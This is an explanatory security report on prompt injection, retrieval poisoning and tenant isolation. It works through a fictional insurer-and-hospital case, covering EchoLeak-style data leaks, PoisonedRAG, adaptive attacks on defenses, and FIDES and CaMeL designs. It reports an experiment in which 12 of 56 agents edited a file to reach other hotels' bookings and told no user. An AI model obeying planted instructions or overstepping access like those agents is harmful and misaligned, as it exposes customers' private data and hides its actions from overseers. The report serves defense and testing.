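Both Rovo attacks fit what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Varonis argues that outside communication is easy to underestimate. In SearchLeak, Copilot had no direct internet access, but the browser and Bing did. The vendor's list of ways data can leave the assistant should therefore include everything that later handles the answer, such as the browser, email software and programs that create file previews.

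### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers built all the attacks described so far, though some reports make them sound like crimes. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "new ReLeak campaign", but ReLeak was Cato's demonstration. Faisal reports that Cato knew of no affected customers, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that it knew of no exploitation. TechRepublic states that GeminiJack affected millions of users, but that figure presumably refers to people who could have been exposed. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* describes only what the flaw could have revealed.

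Microsoft can search its own servers' records for signs of EchoLeak, so its statement that no customers were affected is some evidence that none were. Cato can't search those records, so its statement that it knows of no ReLeak attacks is weaker and mostly reflects what its researchers have heard about. Faisal's opening summary credits Microsoft with saying that ReLeak affected no customers, but the body of the article reports only Cato's weaker statement.

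Victims may also notice little to report. Copilot could leave the malicious email out of its sources, Rovo's chat looked normal afterwards, and a request to Bing or Teams is unremarkable in a company that uses Microsoft's products. A low count of known attacks could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that most of them succeed unnoticed.

Planted instructions exist outside laboratories. Google's security researchers searched public web pages for them and reported in 2026 that most were pranks, attempts to influence what AI systems recommend, or messages telling automated readers to stay away. A smaller number were malicious. These were becoming more common, but most were crude compared with EchoLeak or SearchLeak. A search of public pages can't find an instruction emailed to a single insurer, so it is weak evidence about targeted attacks.

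For the fictional vendor, this probably means a skilled attack on Alder is unlikely in any given week. But Alder's contract may run for years and its claims inbox accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker can try a newly published method just by sending an email. The vendor should design for such an attack even though it can't estimate when one will come.

### Documents that lie without giving orders

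A planted document can do harm without containing any instructions. Suppose Birch's analyst attaches to an invoice a page that reads: "As of January, Alder's approved maximum for a hip replacement is $31,000." The true figure is $24,000. When Alder's claims manager asks for the maximum, the assistant may retrieve the page and repeat the false figure with a citation, even though the model is working correctly. Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning.

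In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how well planted texts can make an assistant give false answers. Each text had two parts. The first made the search engine retrieve the text for a chosen question, and in the simplest version it was the question itself. The second was a short passage, written by a language model, that supported a false answer. The attacker needed no access to the search engine or the model that wrote the answers.

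The researchers planted five such texts for each question in three large public collections and counted how often the assistant gave the false answer. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 model:

| Collection | Genuine texts | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |

The planted texts compete only with texts relevant to the same question, so their share of the whole collection (five among 2.7 million, or about 0.0002%) doesn't show how hard the attack is to dilute. The search passed five texts to the model, so the five planted ones could fill every place and leave the model with no genuine source to compare them with.

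In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later tested 13 attacks on five standard collections and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard collections but were much less effective on the expanded ones, where planted texts faced more competition. The researchers also found that more elaborate retrieval systems, including agents, remained vulnerable.

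The danger therefore depends on how often a fact appears in the tenant's files. Alder's postal address is on thousands of letters, so a false one would usually appear alongside many correct ones. Its price ceiling may be in a single memo, which is closer to the conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Confidential figures tend to appear rarely because companies avoid writing them down in many places.

A malicious employee at a tenant can also poison the collection, and more easily than a stranger can. Suppose a claims handler at Alder has a brother who owns a clinic. The handler can use his own account and normal upload rights to add a false price list that favors the clinic. The file has the correct tenant label, his colleagues are allowed to read it, and it contains no hidden instructions for a scanner to find. He also knows how his colleagues phrase their questions, and he can ask the assistant after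 each upload to see whether the answer has changed.

None of this affects other tenants as long as the file stays in Alder's collection. It would affect them if the handler could add to material that every tenant searches, such as the general medical reference. A false dosage there could reach Birch's doctors even through a correctly filtered search, because they have permission to read the reference. Tenants' users should therefore not be able to add to it, and the vendor itself should review every addition.

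## How far can planted instructions be stopped?

A vendor can try to make the model ignore planted instructions, and can also limit what happens when it follows them. The first approach causes users little inconvenience, but a patient attacker can often find wording that the model will follow. Limits in ordinary code work whatever the wording, but they also block some tasks users want done.

### Making the model resist

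Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT ranks the platform's instructions highest, the user's next, and text from tools lowest. A claimant's letter would rank lowest, so the model should summarize it without following any instructions in it.

Classifiers add a separate check. Anthropic runs detectors, which it calls probes, on tool results before its model acts on them. In some of its products, an "auto mode" also adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In those products, an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

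Researchers used to test such defenses mainly with fixed collections of known attacks, and many defenses did well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed wording, tested it on the defended model, and used the response to revise the wording and try again. More than 500 people also tried to break defenses by hand in an online contest.

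Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist planted instructions, and its failure rate rose from 2% under fixed attacks to 96% under the adaptive attack. Three of the four classifiers failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth failed in 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, the human contestants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

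Many of the successful texts resembled office routine, presenting the attacker's step as a necessary part of the user's task, such as a log entry required by company policy. As with EchoLeak, a classifier can't catch such text without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger with a letter may lack, including large computing budgets and, in the classifier tests, access to the detector's confidence score. Some of the 12 defenses were meant to stop users from misusing a model, which is a different problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results mainly show that a low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defense will perform against an attacker who can revise their attacks.

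### Success rates in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to plant instructions, then reuses the best attacks as a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the model 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

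Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Sixteen AI agents worked in pairs on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 attempts in all. An attack counted as a success only if the model made exactly the tool call that the planted text asked for.

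The table compares these tests with an attack on coding assistants, reported in the Fable 5.1 card, and an attack on an assistant that controls a computer screen, which VentureBeat reported from a February 2026 system card.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Attacker succeeded | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused contest attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
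| Adaptive attack, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Attack on screen control | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Agent swarm, simple tools | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% | Not tested |
| Agent swarm, simple tools | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 320 | 99% each | Not tested |

Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from contest attacks written against other models, while its 31 of 40 comes from a coding attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely have this advantage, because they don't know the target system and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This argument is less reassuring for a vendor whose free trials let attackers rehearse. That vendor might reasonably plan on the low rate for people who resend published attacks, and on something closer to the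 high rate for people who prepare. Coding is also harder to defend than the work Alder's assistant does. In the contest benchmark, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the scenarios with ordinary tools.

The swarm's targets were harmless actions, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them because a model that has been fooled may still refuse an action that looks harmful, which would make it seem more resistant than it is. This choice suits Alder's case, where looking up a price and mentioning it in a letter are both everyday tasks.

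Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts. When Argon itself was the attacker, resistance fell to 87% at 150 attempts and 66% at the full budget. A perfect score can therefore reflect a weak attacker. The researchers had switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, so the real product should do better. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts per scenario.

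The best result for combined safeguards comes from a browser test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. They succeeded in 11 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For the older Opus 4.8, the number fell from 81 to 1, so the safeguards contributed more than the newer model did. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, claims more than this result supports. According to the September card, the attacks in its own browser test were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused. If the July test worked the same way, nobody had adapted the attacks to auto mode.

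Choosing a robust model is worthwhile, because the gap between 34% and 99% is large and users lose nothing by it. But the vendor has to check each version. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 7 of the 40 coding scenarios, far fewer than for the newer and more capable Fable 5.1. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published an analysis criticizing Anthropic for reporting weaker protection in Claude Mythos 5 beneath a reassuring headline. Failure rates also depend on the test. Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, and 4.8% of the time on a larger set of attacks in September.

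### Why a complete fix may never come

In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position that month. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a user's text changes the meaning of a database query. Developers can prevent SQL injection, but the NCSC says they may never eliminate prompt injection in the same way, because a language model doesn't separate commands from data. It advises them to limit the damage an attack can do.

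Both positions mean that a vendor shouldn't design a product that is safe only if the rate is zero, though neither rules out that rates could keep falling. Kurakin and colleagues, who work for a company that trains such models, also conclude that training shouldn't be the only defense.

The problem grows when several suppliers share one conversation, as they do with ChatGPT Apps, which are outside companies' programs that run inside ChatGPT. The number of these apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. Wang and colleagues found that the user and all the connected apps write into a single context, with no labels to show who wrote what. A malicious sightseeing app could leave a note there that the user prefers Osaka to Tokyo. When the user later asked for a hotel in Tokyo, the model would use a legitimate booking app to search for hotels in Osaka instead. The researchers made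 such attacks work on six ChatGPT models.

The researchers also found two undocumented settings that let an app give its text the same priority as the platform's and hide it from the user. OpenAI could remove those settings, which were still available when the researchers published. Apps would still share a context, a deliberate choice that lets them build on one another's results. An assistant with connectors from several suppliers has the same weakness, even if each supplier is honest about everything its connector does with its own data.

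Wang and colleagues propose giving each app a separate context and passing only checked results between them. They concede that this would still leak, because results are ordinary prose. An operating system can check a message's type and sender without acting on its contents, but a model has to read prose to check it, and may follow instructions in it. Their argument applies to free text, however. If an app may return only a hotel's number from a fixed list, ordinary code can check the result completely.

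### At most two out of three

If a session lacks any one part of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outside communication), an attacker can't use a planted instruction to steal private data, even if the model obeys it.

Meta published a similar design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. In one session, an assistant should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires human supervision or another reliable check. The rule covers more than theft, because "change things" includes replacing Birch's bank details with an attacker's.

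Alder's assistant could offer separate kinds of session:

| Task | Untrusted text | Private data | Sends or changes things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a claimant's letter and compare it with past claims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email a price analysis to a supervisor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sort the public inbox into queues | Yes | No | Yes |

The rule is easy to explain and audit but harder to follow than it looks. Alder's document store holds letters alongside price lists, so a search for the price analysis can retrieve an outsider's text and give the second "no" session all three properties. A saved memory can carry planted text from Monday's session into Tuesday's. The first task can also send data out if the browser is able to load an image from an address the model wrote.

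An assistant with only two of the properties can still cause some harm. A planted letter could lead it to distort the summary or send a rival's claim to the wrong queue. The rule limits the worst outcomes, but preventing these depends on the model's own resistance to planted instructions.

### Following the data with CaMeL and FIDES

Applying the rule to a whole session blocks harmless actions. If the claims manager reads one letter, her assistant can't send anything for the rest of the session, even a lunch invitation. Two research designs instead track individual pieces of data and use ordinary code to decide whether to allow each action.

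Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but none of the emails or documents, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from a document, such as an invoice number, a second model reads the document and returns the value. This model has no tools.
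4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the vendor's rules.

A planted letter can make the second model return a wrong invoice number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the letter. The drawback is that the planning model has to set out the steps in advance, so it can't carry out a request like "fill in this form as the attached guide explains", where the steps are in the guide.

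Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), allows more flexibility. It lets the model choose each step after receiving the result of the last one, but replaces untrusted results with names, such as `#email_1` for an email. The model can pass that name to a tool, or ask an isolated second model to summarize the email, with the summary stored under a new name.

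Every piece of data has two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both may read it. FIDES then applies two checks before the assistant sends anything:

1. The decision to act came from trusted text only.
2. *C* ⊆ *R*(*x*), where *C* is the set of people who will receive the message and *R*(*x*) is the set who may read its contents.

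### A planted email at Alder

Suppose Alder's claims manager asks the assistant to summarize the day's emails from claimants and send the summary to her supervisor. One of the emails contains a hidden request to send this month's claims file to an outside address. An assistant that lets the model read the emails, but has the label checks, would behave like this:

```
Model requests:  send_email(to: outside address, body: claims file)

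Labels:          decision    untrusted, because the model has read the emails
                 claims file readable by Alder's claims team

Check 1:         Did the decision come from trusted text only?    No
Check 2:         May the recipient read everything in the body?   No

Result:          refused
```

The claims file stays at Alder even though the model followed the email's planted instructions. Rewording the email would not help the attacker, because neither check depends on the wording. Either check alone would have blocked this request.

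The first check would also block the summary the manager asked for, because the model had read untrusted emails before deciding to send it. FIDES solves this by hiding the emails' contents from the model. The model fetches them as `#email_1`, has the isolated model write a summary called `#summary_1`, and sends that to the supervisor. The first check passes because the decision to send the summary and the choice of recipient come from the manager's request. The second passes because her supervisor belongs to the claims team and may read the contents.

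The checks also catch disguised data. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, an assistant revealed revenue of $7 million by proposing a meeting on May 7. With these labels, the date would inherit the revenue figure's list of readers, which wouldn't include the outsider.

They could even stop some leaks between tenants. If the vendor labels a shared cache as readable by both Alder and Birch, the second check stops Alder's session from writing the price ceiling there. But the vendor has to know that a component can carry data, and OpenAI's package store shows how easy that is to miss.

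### What the labels cost and what they miss

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks and a set of planted instructions. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with the label checks. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers examined and rejected. For example, AgentDojo had scored a blocked action as completed.

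The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it. All three versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Type of task | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Chat | 93 | 20 | 48 |
| Average of the four | 84 | 42 | 50 |

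An assistant that fails at half its tasks would be hard to sell. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden items. With o1, a stronger model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better still. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks asked the assistant to read a bill and do what it said, which the checks forbid. A better model won't complete those tasks either.

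The loss would probably be smaller for Alder's assistant than for a general office agent, because Alder's assistant mostly answers questions, and FIDES doesn't check answers shown to the user. That default would have missed EchoLeak, where the answer carried the data out. A vendor that adopts the design must either check answers like any other message or make sure that displaying them can't send requests to other servers.

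Labels also don't stop a planted email from making a summary false, and they can miss what an action reveals. Suppose the assistant sends Birch one of two standard letters, depending on whether Birch's proposed price is below Alder's ceiling. Neither letter contains confidential text, but Birch learns something about the ceiling from each reply. If Birch knew only that the ceiling was below $50,000, ten well-chosen proposals would narrow it to a range of about $50.

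The perfect score also depended on labeling fields correctly. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A vendor doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it has to decide which ones an outsider can write to.

There is little evidence yet on how well such designs resist attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another defense that works outside the model. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. The authors warn that this was a single handmade attack on one weak model. The main reason to trust code-based checks is that a rule about recipients doesn't depend on how a planted instruction is worded, so an attacker would need to exploit a mistake in the rules, the labels or the code.

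### Closing the exits

Most vendors won't rebuild their assistant around labels before launch, but they can close the exits that past attacks used.

Remote images are the easiest feature to give up. The server can delete image addresses from every answer before sending any of it to the browser, which avoids the delay that SearchLeak exploited. Charts and logos can still come from the vendor's own server, under addresses that the model can't write.

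Links need more care because users want to open the sources of an answer. The model can cite a source by number, and ordinary code can turn the number into a link. Because the model doesn't write the link's address, a planted instruction can't make it hide a price there. Other web addresses can appear as plain text, or not at all.

If the assistant must contact outside servers, an allowlist should name exact addresses and apply to every machine that handles the answer, including the one that creates file previews. The vendor should exclude any service that will fetch another address on request, as Bing and Teams did for Copilot's attackers. It should also exclude any site where a stranger can read what visitors submit. Email recipients should come from the user's request or Alder's address book, never from a retrieved document.

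A filter on the finished answer can catch some of what remains. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), nothing leaked through output filtering in 15,000 attacks. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest held for about 250 rounds. The attackers typed their attacks directly rather than planting them in documents. Output filtering suits passwords and keys because the vendor knows their exact form. It is much less reliable for Alder's price ceiling, which a model could write as "twenty-four thousand", "24k" or "double last year's figure".

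### Asking the user first

Many products ask the user to confirm before the assistant sends or changes anything. This is the usual way to satisfy the Rule of Two when a task needs all three properties, and it works if the user reads each request carefully. But Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue. If the claims manager gets 40 requests a day and one in 5,000 is malicious, she will see a malicious one about every six months, and by then she will probably be approving requests without reading them.

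Careful reading doesn't always help either, as the disguised revenue figure showed. The planted text may also influence the model's explanation for its request.

The vendor can make confirmations rarer and more informative. An email to a colleague who is already allowed to read its contents needs no confirmation. For a new outside recipient, ordinary code should show the exact address, the full message, any attachments and the files the assistant used to write the message. The manager can then judge a specific warning, such as "This message draws on a confidential price list and will go to an address Alder has never written to." For actions that are hard to reverse, such as a change of bank details, a second person should confirm outside the assistant, for example by calling Birch on a number already on file.

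### Marking outside text when it arrives

All of these controls work better if the system records which text came from outsiders. The best time to do this is when the text arrives, because the upload software can identify whether a file came through the claims inbox, from a supplier or from an Alder employee. It can attach that origin to every chunk, next to the tenant label.

Warning the model in the prompt about a chunk's origin is similar to Spotlighting, and an adaptive attacker can defeat it. The origin label is much more effective when ordinary code acts on it. As soon as a search returns an outsider's chunk, the orchestrator can turn off the tools that send or change things for the rest of the session. It can also show the manager that a price came from a Birch invoice, which would help against a planted page that gives a false ceiling.

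Some outside text doesn't need to be searchable by default. Alder could keep claimants' letters out of general searches and let the assistant read one only when somebody opens that claim. A planted letter would then reach the model in a few sessions about one claimant, instead of whenever a question happened to match it. The manager would be able to ask about all letters at once only in a session that can't send anything.

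Upload software can also remove text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. This is easy to do and stops the crudest attacks, but it misses instructions in visible text, such as one on page 30 of a medical report that nobody reads to the end.

Text can lose the label showing where it came from during ordinary work. When an Alder employee pastes part of a letter containing a planted sentence into an internal memo, the software records the memo as Alder's own and treats the sentence as trusted. The vendor can carry the label over when the assistant writes a summary or a memory, but not when people retype text or copy it from another program. Alder may therefore want to keep outgoing tools off by default, even in sessions that seem to contain only its own documents, and turn them on for the few tasks that need them.

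## How can isolation be tested, and what does a clean test prove?

An internal beta has only one tenant, so it can't test the boundary between tenants. Before admitting enterprise customers, the vendor can create two fake ones, an insurer and a hospital group modeled on Alder and Birch. They should run on the system that real customers will use, since a copy may have different settings.

The two test tenants' files should overlap in subject as much as possible. If the insurer's files were all about hip replacements and the hospital's all about parking, a search would rarely return the wrong tenant's files even without a tenant filter, so a clean result would mean little. The tester can write pairs of contracts, price lists and memos that differ only in names and figures. One test user should have an account at both tenants, like the billing consultant who works for both Alder and Birch.

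The test also needs several attacking accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) measured how well attackers could detect a target document in a system that adds random noise to its search scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, one account scored 0.598 and 20 accounts working together scored 0.814.

### Canaries that a search can find

A canary is a unique marker string stored in one tenant's data, so its appearance in another tenant's session proves a leak. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits leaks of private examples from a model's context using three kinds of canary: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a string of 16 rare word fragments.

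Random digits are the easiest to detect, because software can search every log for them. But a search that matches by meaning won't find them when somebody asks about hip replacements unless the tester puts them in a passage on that subject. Even then, the model may leave them out of its answer because they look like noise. An invented fact, such as "we pay at most $23,417 for a hip replacement", is more likely to appear in the answer. Each test document can contain both random digits and an invented fact.

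An exact-match search for a canary, such as a planted dollar figure, will miss a leak if the model rounds the figure to "about $23,400". *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) combined three detectors: exact matching of canaries, a comparison of structured fields, and a language model that checks whether a text reveals the information in other words.

Every place that stores data needs its own canary. If a file's text, its name and a saved memory each contain a different canary, the leaked string shows where the leak began. The tester should keep canaries out of the questions, because the assistant may repeat a canary it reads there. *ContextLeak* asked the model whether a given canary appeared in the private material, so it had to add "and not this prompt" to the question.

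### Every path, from the wrong tenant

The tester now logs in as a hospital user and tries to reach the insurer's canaries, then does the reverse. Redfox Cybersecurity's *Testing multi-tenant AI applications for data leakage* recommends a separate test plan for each part that tenants share.

| Path | What the tester does at the hospital | Where to look for the insurer's canary |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and search | Asks questions that the insurer's memos answer best | Chunks returned by the search, before and after filtering |
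| Tools | Requests the insurer's invoice numbers | Tool inputs and results |
| Caches | Repeats the insurer's questions, word for word and reworded | Saved answers and counts of cached tokens |
| Memory | Uses the consultant's hospital account after a session at the insurer | Notes loaded into the context |
| Exports and previews | Opens the insurer's files by their identifiers | The returned file, including its name |
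| Logs | Opens every log and trace the hospital may view | The full text of each entry |
| Background jobs | Schedules both tenants' summaries for the same minute | The summary and the records the job read |

A system that returned nothing to anyone would pass all these tests. Each probe therefore needs a positive control, in which one of the insurer's own users makes the same request and receives the canary.

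The test software can be faulty too. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested an assistant's access to a multi-tenant hotel-management system and found that some of their earlier checks could never fail, because they recorded a fixed verdict instead of calculating one from the results. A tester can catch this by running the tests on a private copy of the system with the tenant filter turned off. The tests should report leaks at once, as Arceo and Narsing's probes did when nothing checked permissions.

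### Heavy load, lost access and deleted files

Some leaks happen only with unlucky timing, such as the 2023 ChatGPT leak, which occurred when a user's request was canceled at the wrong moment. A script can look for similar faults by sending thousands of requests from both tenants at once, canceling some halfway, restarting a server during others, and searching every response for the other tenant's canary. The test has to be automated because rare faults take many requests to find. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 requests.

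To test revoked access, the tester gives a hospital user an open conversation, a scheduled job and an action awaiting approval, then revokes her access to the folder all three rely on. The tester tries each of them immediately, a minute later and the next day. This measures the delay between revoking access and the access actually ending, which the vendor can compare with what it promises customers.

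After the insurer deletes a file, the tester looks for the file's canary in search results, saved answers, memories, previews and traces. The test should include deletions interrupted by a crash or lost connection, because code that works under normal conditions may leave files behind after a failure.

The tester should also plant letters in the insurer's inbox. Some should contain instructions for the assistant to send a canary to a server the tester controls, which tests whether data can leave over the internet. Others should contain instructions to write the canary somewhere the hospital can read, which tests whether the two attacks can combine across the tenant boundary.

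### What counts as a leak

For each path, the cross-tenant leakage rate is

(probes that brought at least one item of another tenant's data into the session) ÷ (all cross-tenant probes on that path).

Arceo and Narsing count a probe as a leak if the search returns even one forbidden chunk, whether or not the model mentions it. This is the right choice, because the model may ignore the chunk in one response and quote it in another. If a second check removes the chunk before it reaches the context, that counts as a filter failure, not a leak.

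Combining results from different paths into one leak rate can hide a serious fault. If 300 chat probes find no leaks and all ten cache probes find one, the combined rate is 10 ÷ 310, or about 3%. That looks like an occasional problem, even though the cache leaked in every test.

A test that checks only the assistant's answers would miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave teams of AI agents tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. In one workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Private data that the task didn't require appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of the multi-agent runs, and in the answer, the agents' messages or their shared memory in 68.9%. Checking only the answers would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. These rates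 don't apply to tenant isolation, because the researchers tested older models such as GPT-4o and counted unnecessary sharing between agents in the same system.

An attacker may also hide the leak on purpose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios, 34 of which required an attack to leave no sign of itself in the final answer. Contestants still produced 8,648 successful attacks in total. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked which tools the model had called, which is also the safest approach for a vendor.

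Logs also need careful design. In one of Baig and colleagues' experiments, the tool had no parameter for choosing a hotel, so an agent couldn't request another hotel's bookings through it. Twelve of 56 agents still got them by using a command line to change which hotel the tool server assigned them to, and none of the twelve told the user. The first detector flagged sessions that used an unfamiliar file and caught only five of the twelve, because the other seven had edited the file they already had. A log of the active hotel at each call revealed all twelve.

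The experiment kept the hotel's identity in an ordinary file that agents could edit, whereas the deployed system uses a signed token. In the experiment, some agents used another session's file, and the log then attributed their actions to that session. The vendor's log should therefore record both the active tenant and the identity that the login server verified, so a tester can compare them.

### What zero leaks in 300 probes means

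If each probe has the same chance *p* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that *n* probes all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 would be surprising if the true rate were above 1%, but unremarkable if it were 0.3%.

If *n* probes find no leak, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the leakage rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is almost the same for more than 30 probes.

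An attacker can try more than once, so the last column shows the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts if the true leak rate equals the limit.

| Probes without a leak | Upper limit on the leakage rate | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The 90 and 300 are the sizes of Arceo and Narsing's two clean tests. The true rate may well be zero in both, but the counts alone aren't enough to show that.

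*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a result of zero harms. The same applies to isolation tests. If the detector recognizes only half of all leaks, 300 clean probes provide only as much evidence as 150 would with a perfect detector, and the limit doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Why even that limit may mislead

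The rule of 3/*n* suits surgery because the next patient probably resembles the previous ones, but an attacker's next attempt may look nothing like the tester's probes. If all 300 probes are chat questions and the flaw is in the file preview, the leakage rate for chat may be zero while every attempt through the preview succeeds. The calculated limit of 1% (3/300) would apply only to questions like those in the test.

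Repeating a test adds less evidence than it seems to. If a search filter always treats the same request the same way, sending that request 300 times shows no more than sending it once. Rewording the request helps only if the new wording could affect the outcome.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, describe the same problem for planted instructions. A system is only as robust as its weakest point, so a test that omits a technique can make the system look safer than it is. They cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attack in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. Their own tool tries 132 variants and reports both how many kinds of attack work and how often attacks succeed.

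A vendor should therefore publish the paths and techniques it tested along with the number of probes. Alder can learn much less from "no leaks in 300 probes" than from "no leaks in 300 probes on each of these seven paths, using these techniques".

### The Burn-After-Use tests

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested a design that gives each tenant its own model instance and document store, and deletes conversations and uploaded files after use. The "tenants" were three departments of one simulated company: personnel, finance, and research and development.

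The researchers asked each department's assistant for another department's secrets and report that no prompt succeeded. They don't report how many prompts they tried, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the success rate. At 95% confidence, that limit would be about 10% after 30 failed prompts and 0.1% after 3,000.

They then ran 55 tests on the surrounding infrastructure and 72 on deletion.

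| What the researchers tested | Failures | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of tenants' database passwords | 2 of 35 | 94% |
| Separation of tenants' log entries | 2 of 20 | 90% |
| Deletion of files on the user's device | 3 of 30 | 90% |
| Deletion of data on the server | 4 of 30 | 87% |
| A timer that triggers deletion | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| Protection against screen capture | Not measured | 50%, assumed |

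Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 92% for the first two rows and 76.75% for the other four. The second average includes the assumed 50% and would be about 86% without it. Neither average is much use to a customer, because a stolen database password could expose every document in a store, while a log entry might expose one sentence. The samples are also small. If the log entries were independent, two failures in 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

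The individual failures are more useful than the averages. Some files remained because the program crashed during deletion, and others remained on the server because it sent its deletion request only once and the connection failed. A vendor can fix the second problem by repeating the request until the server confirms it, then test the fix by cutting the connection on purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as "quantifiable guarantees", but deletion failed in nine of the 70 runs with counted results (13%).

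### What code can prove

Some claims don't need a failure rate because every case can be checked. For example, a developer can confirm that every database query carries a tenant filter by checking each place where the code creates a query. But a tester can only sample how the model responds to planted instructions, so a claim that it resists them needs a failure rate.

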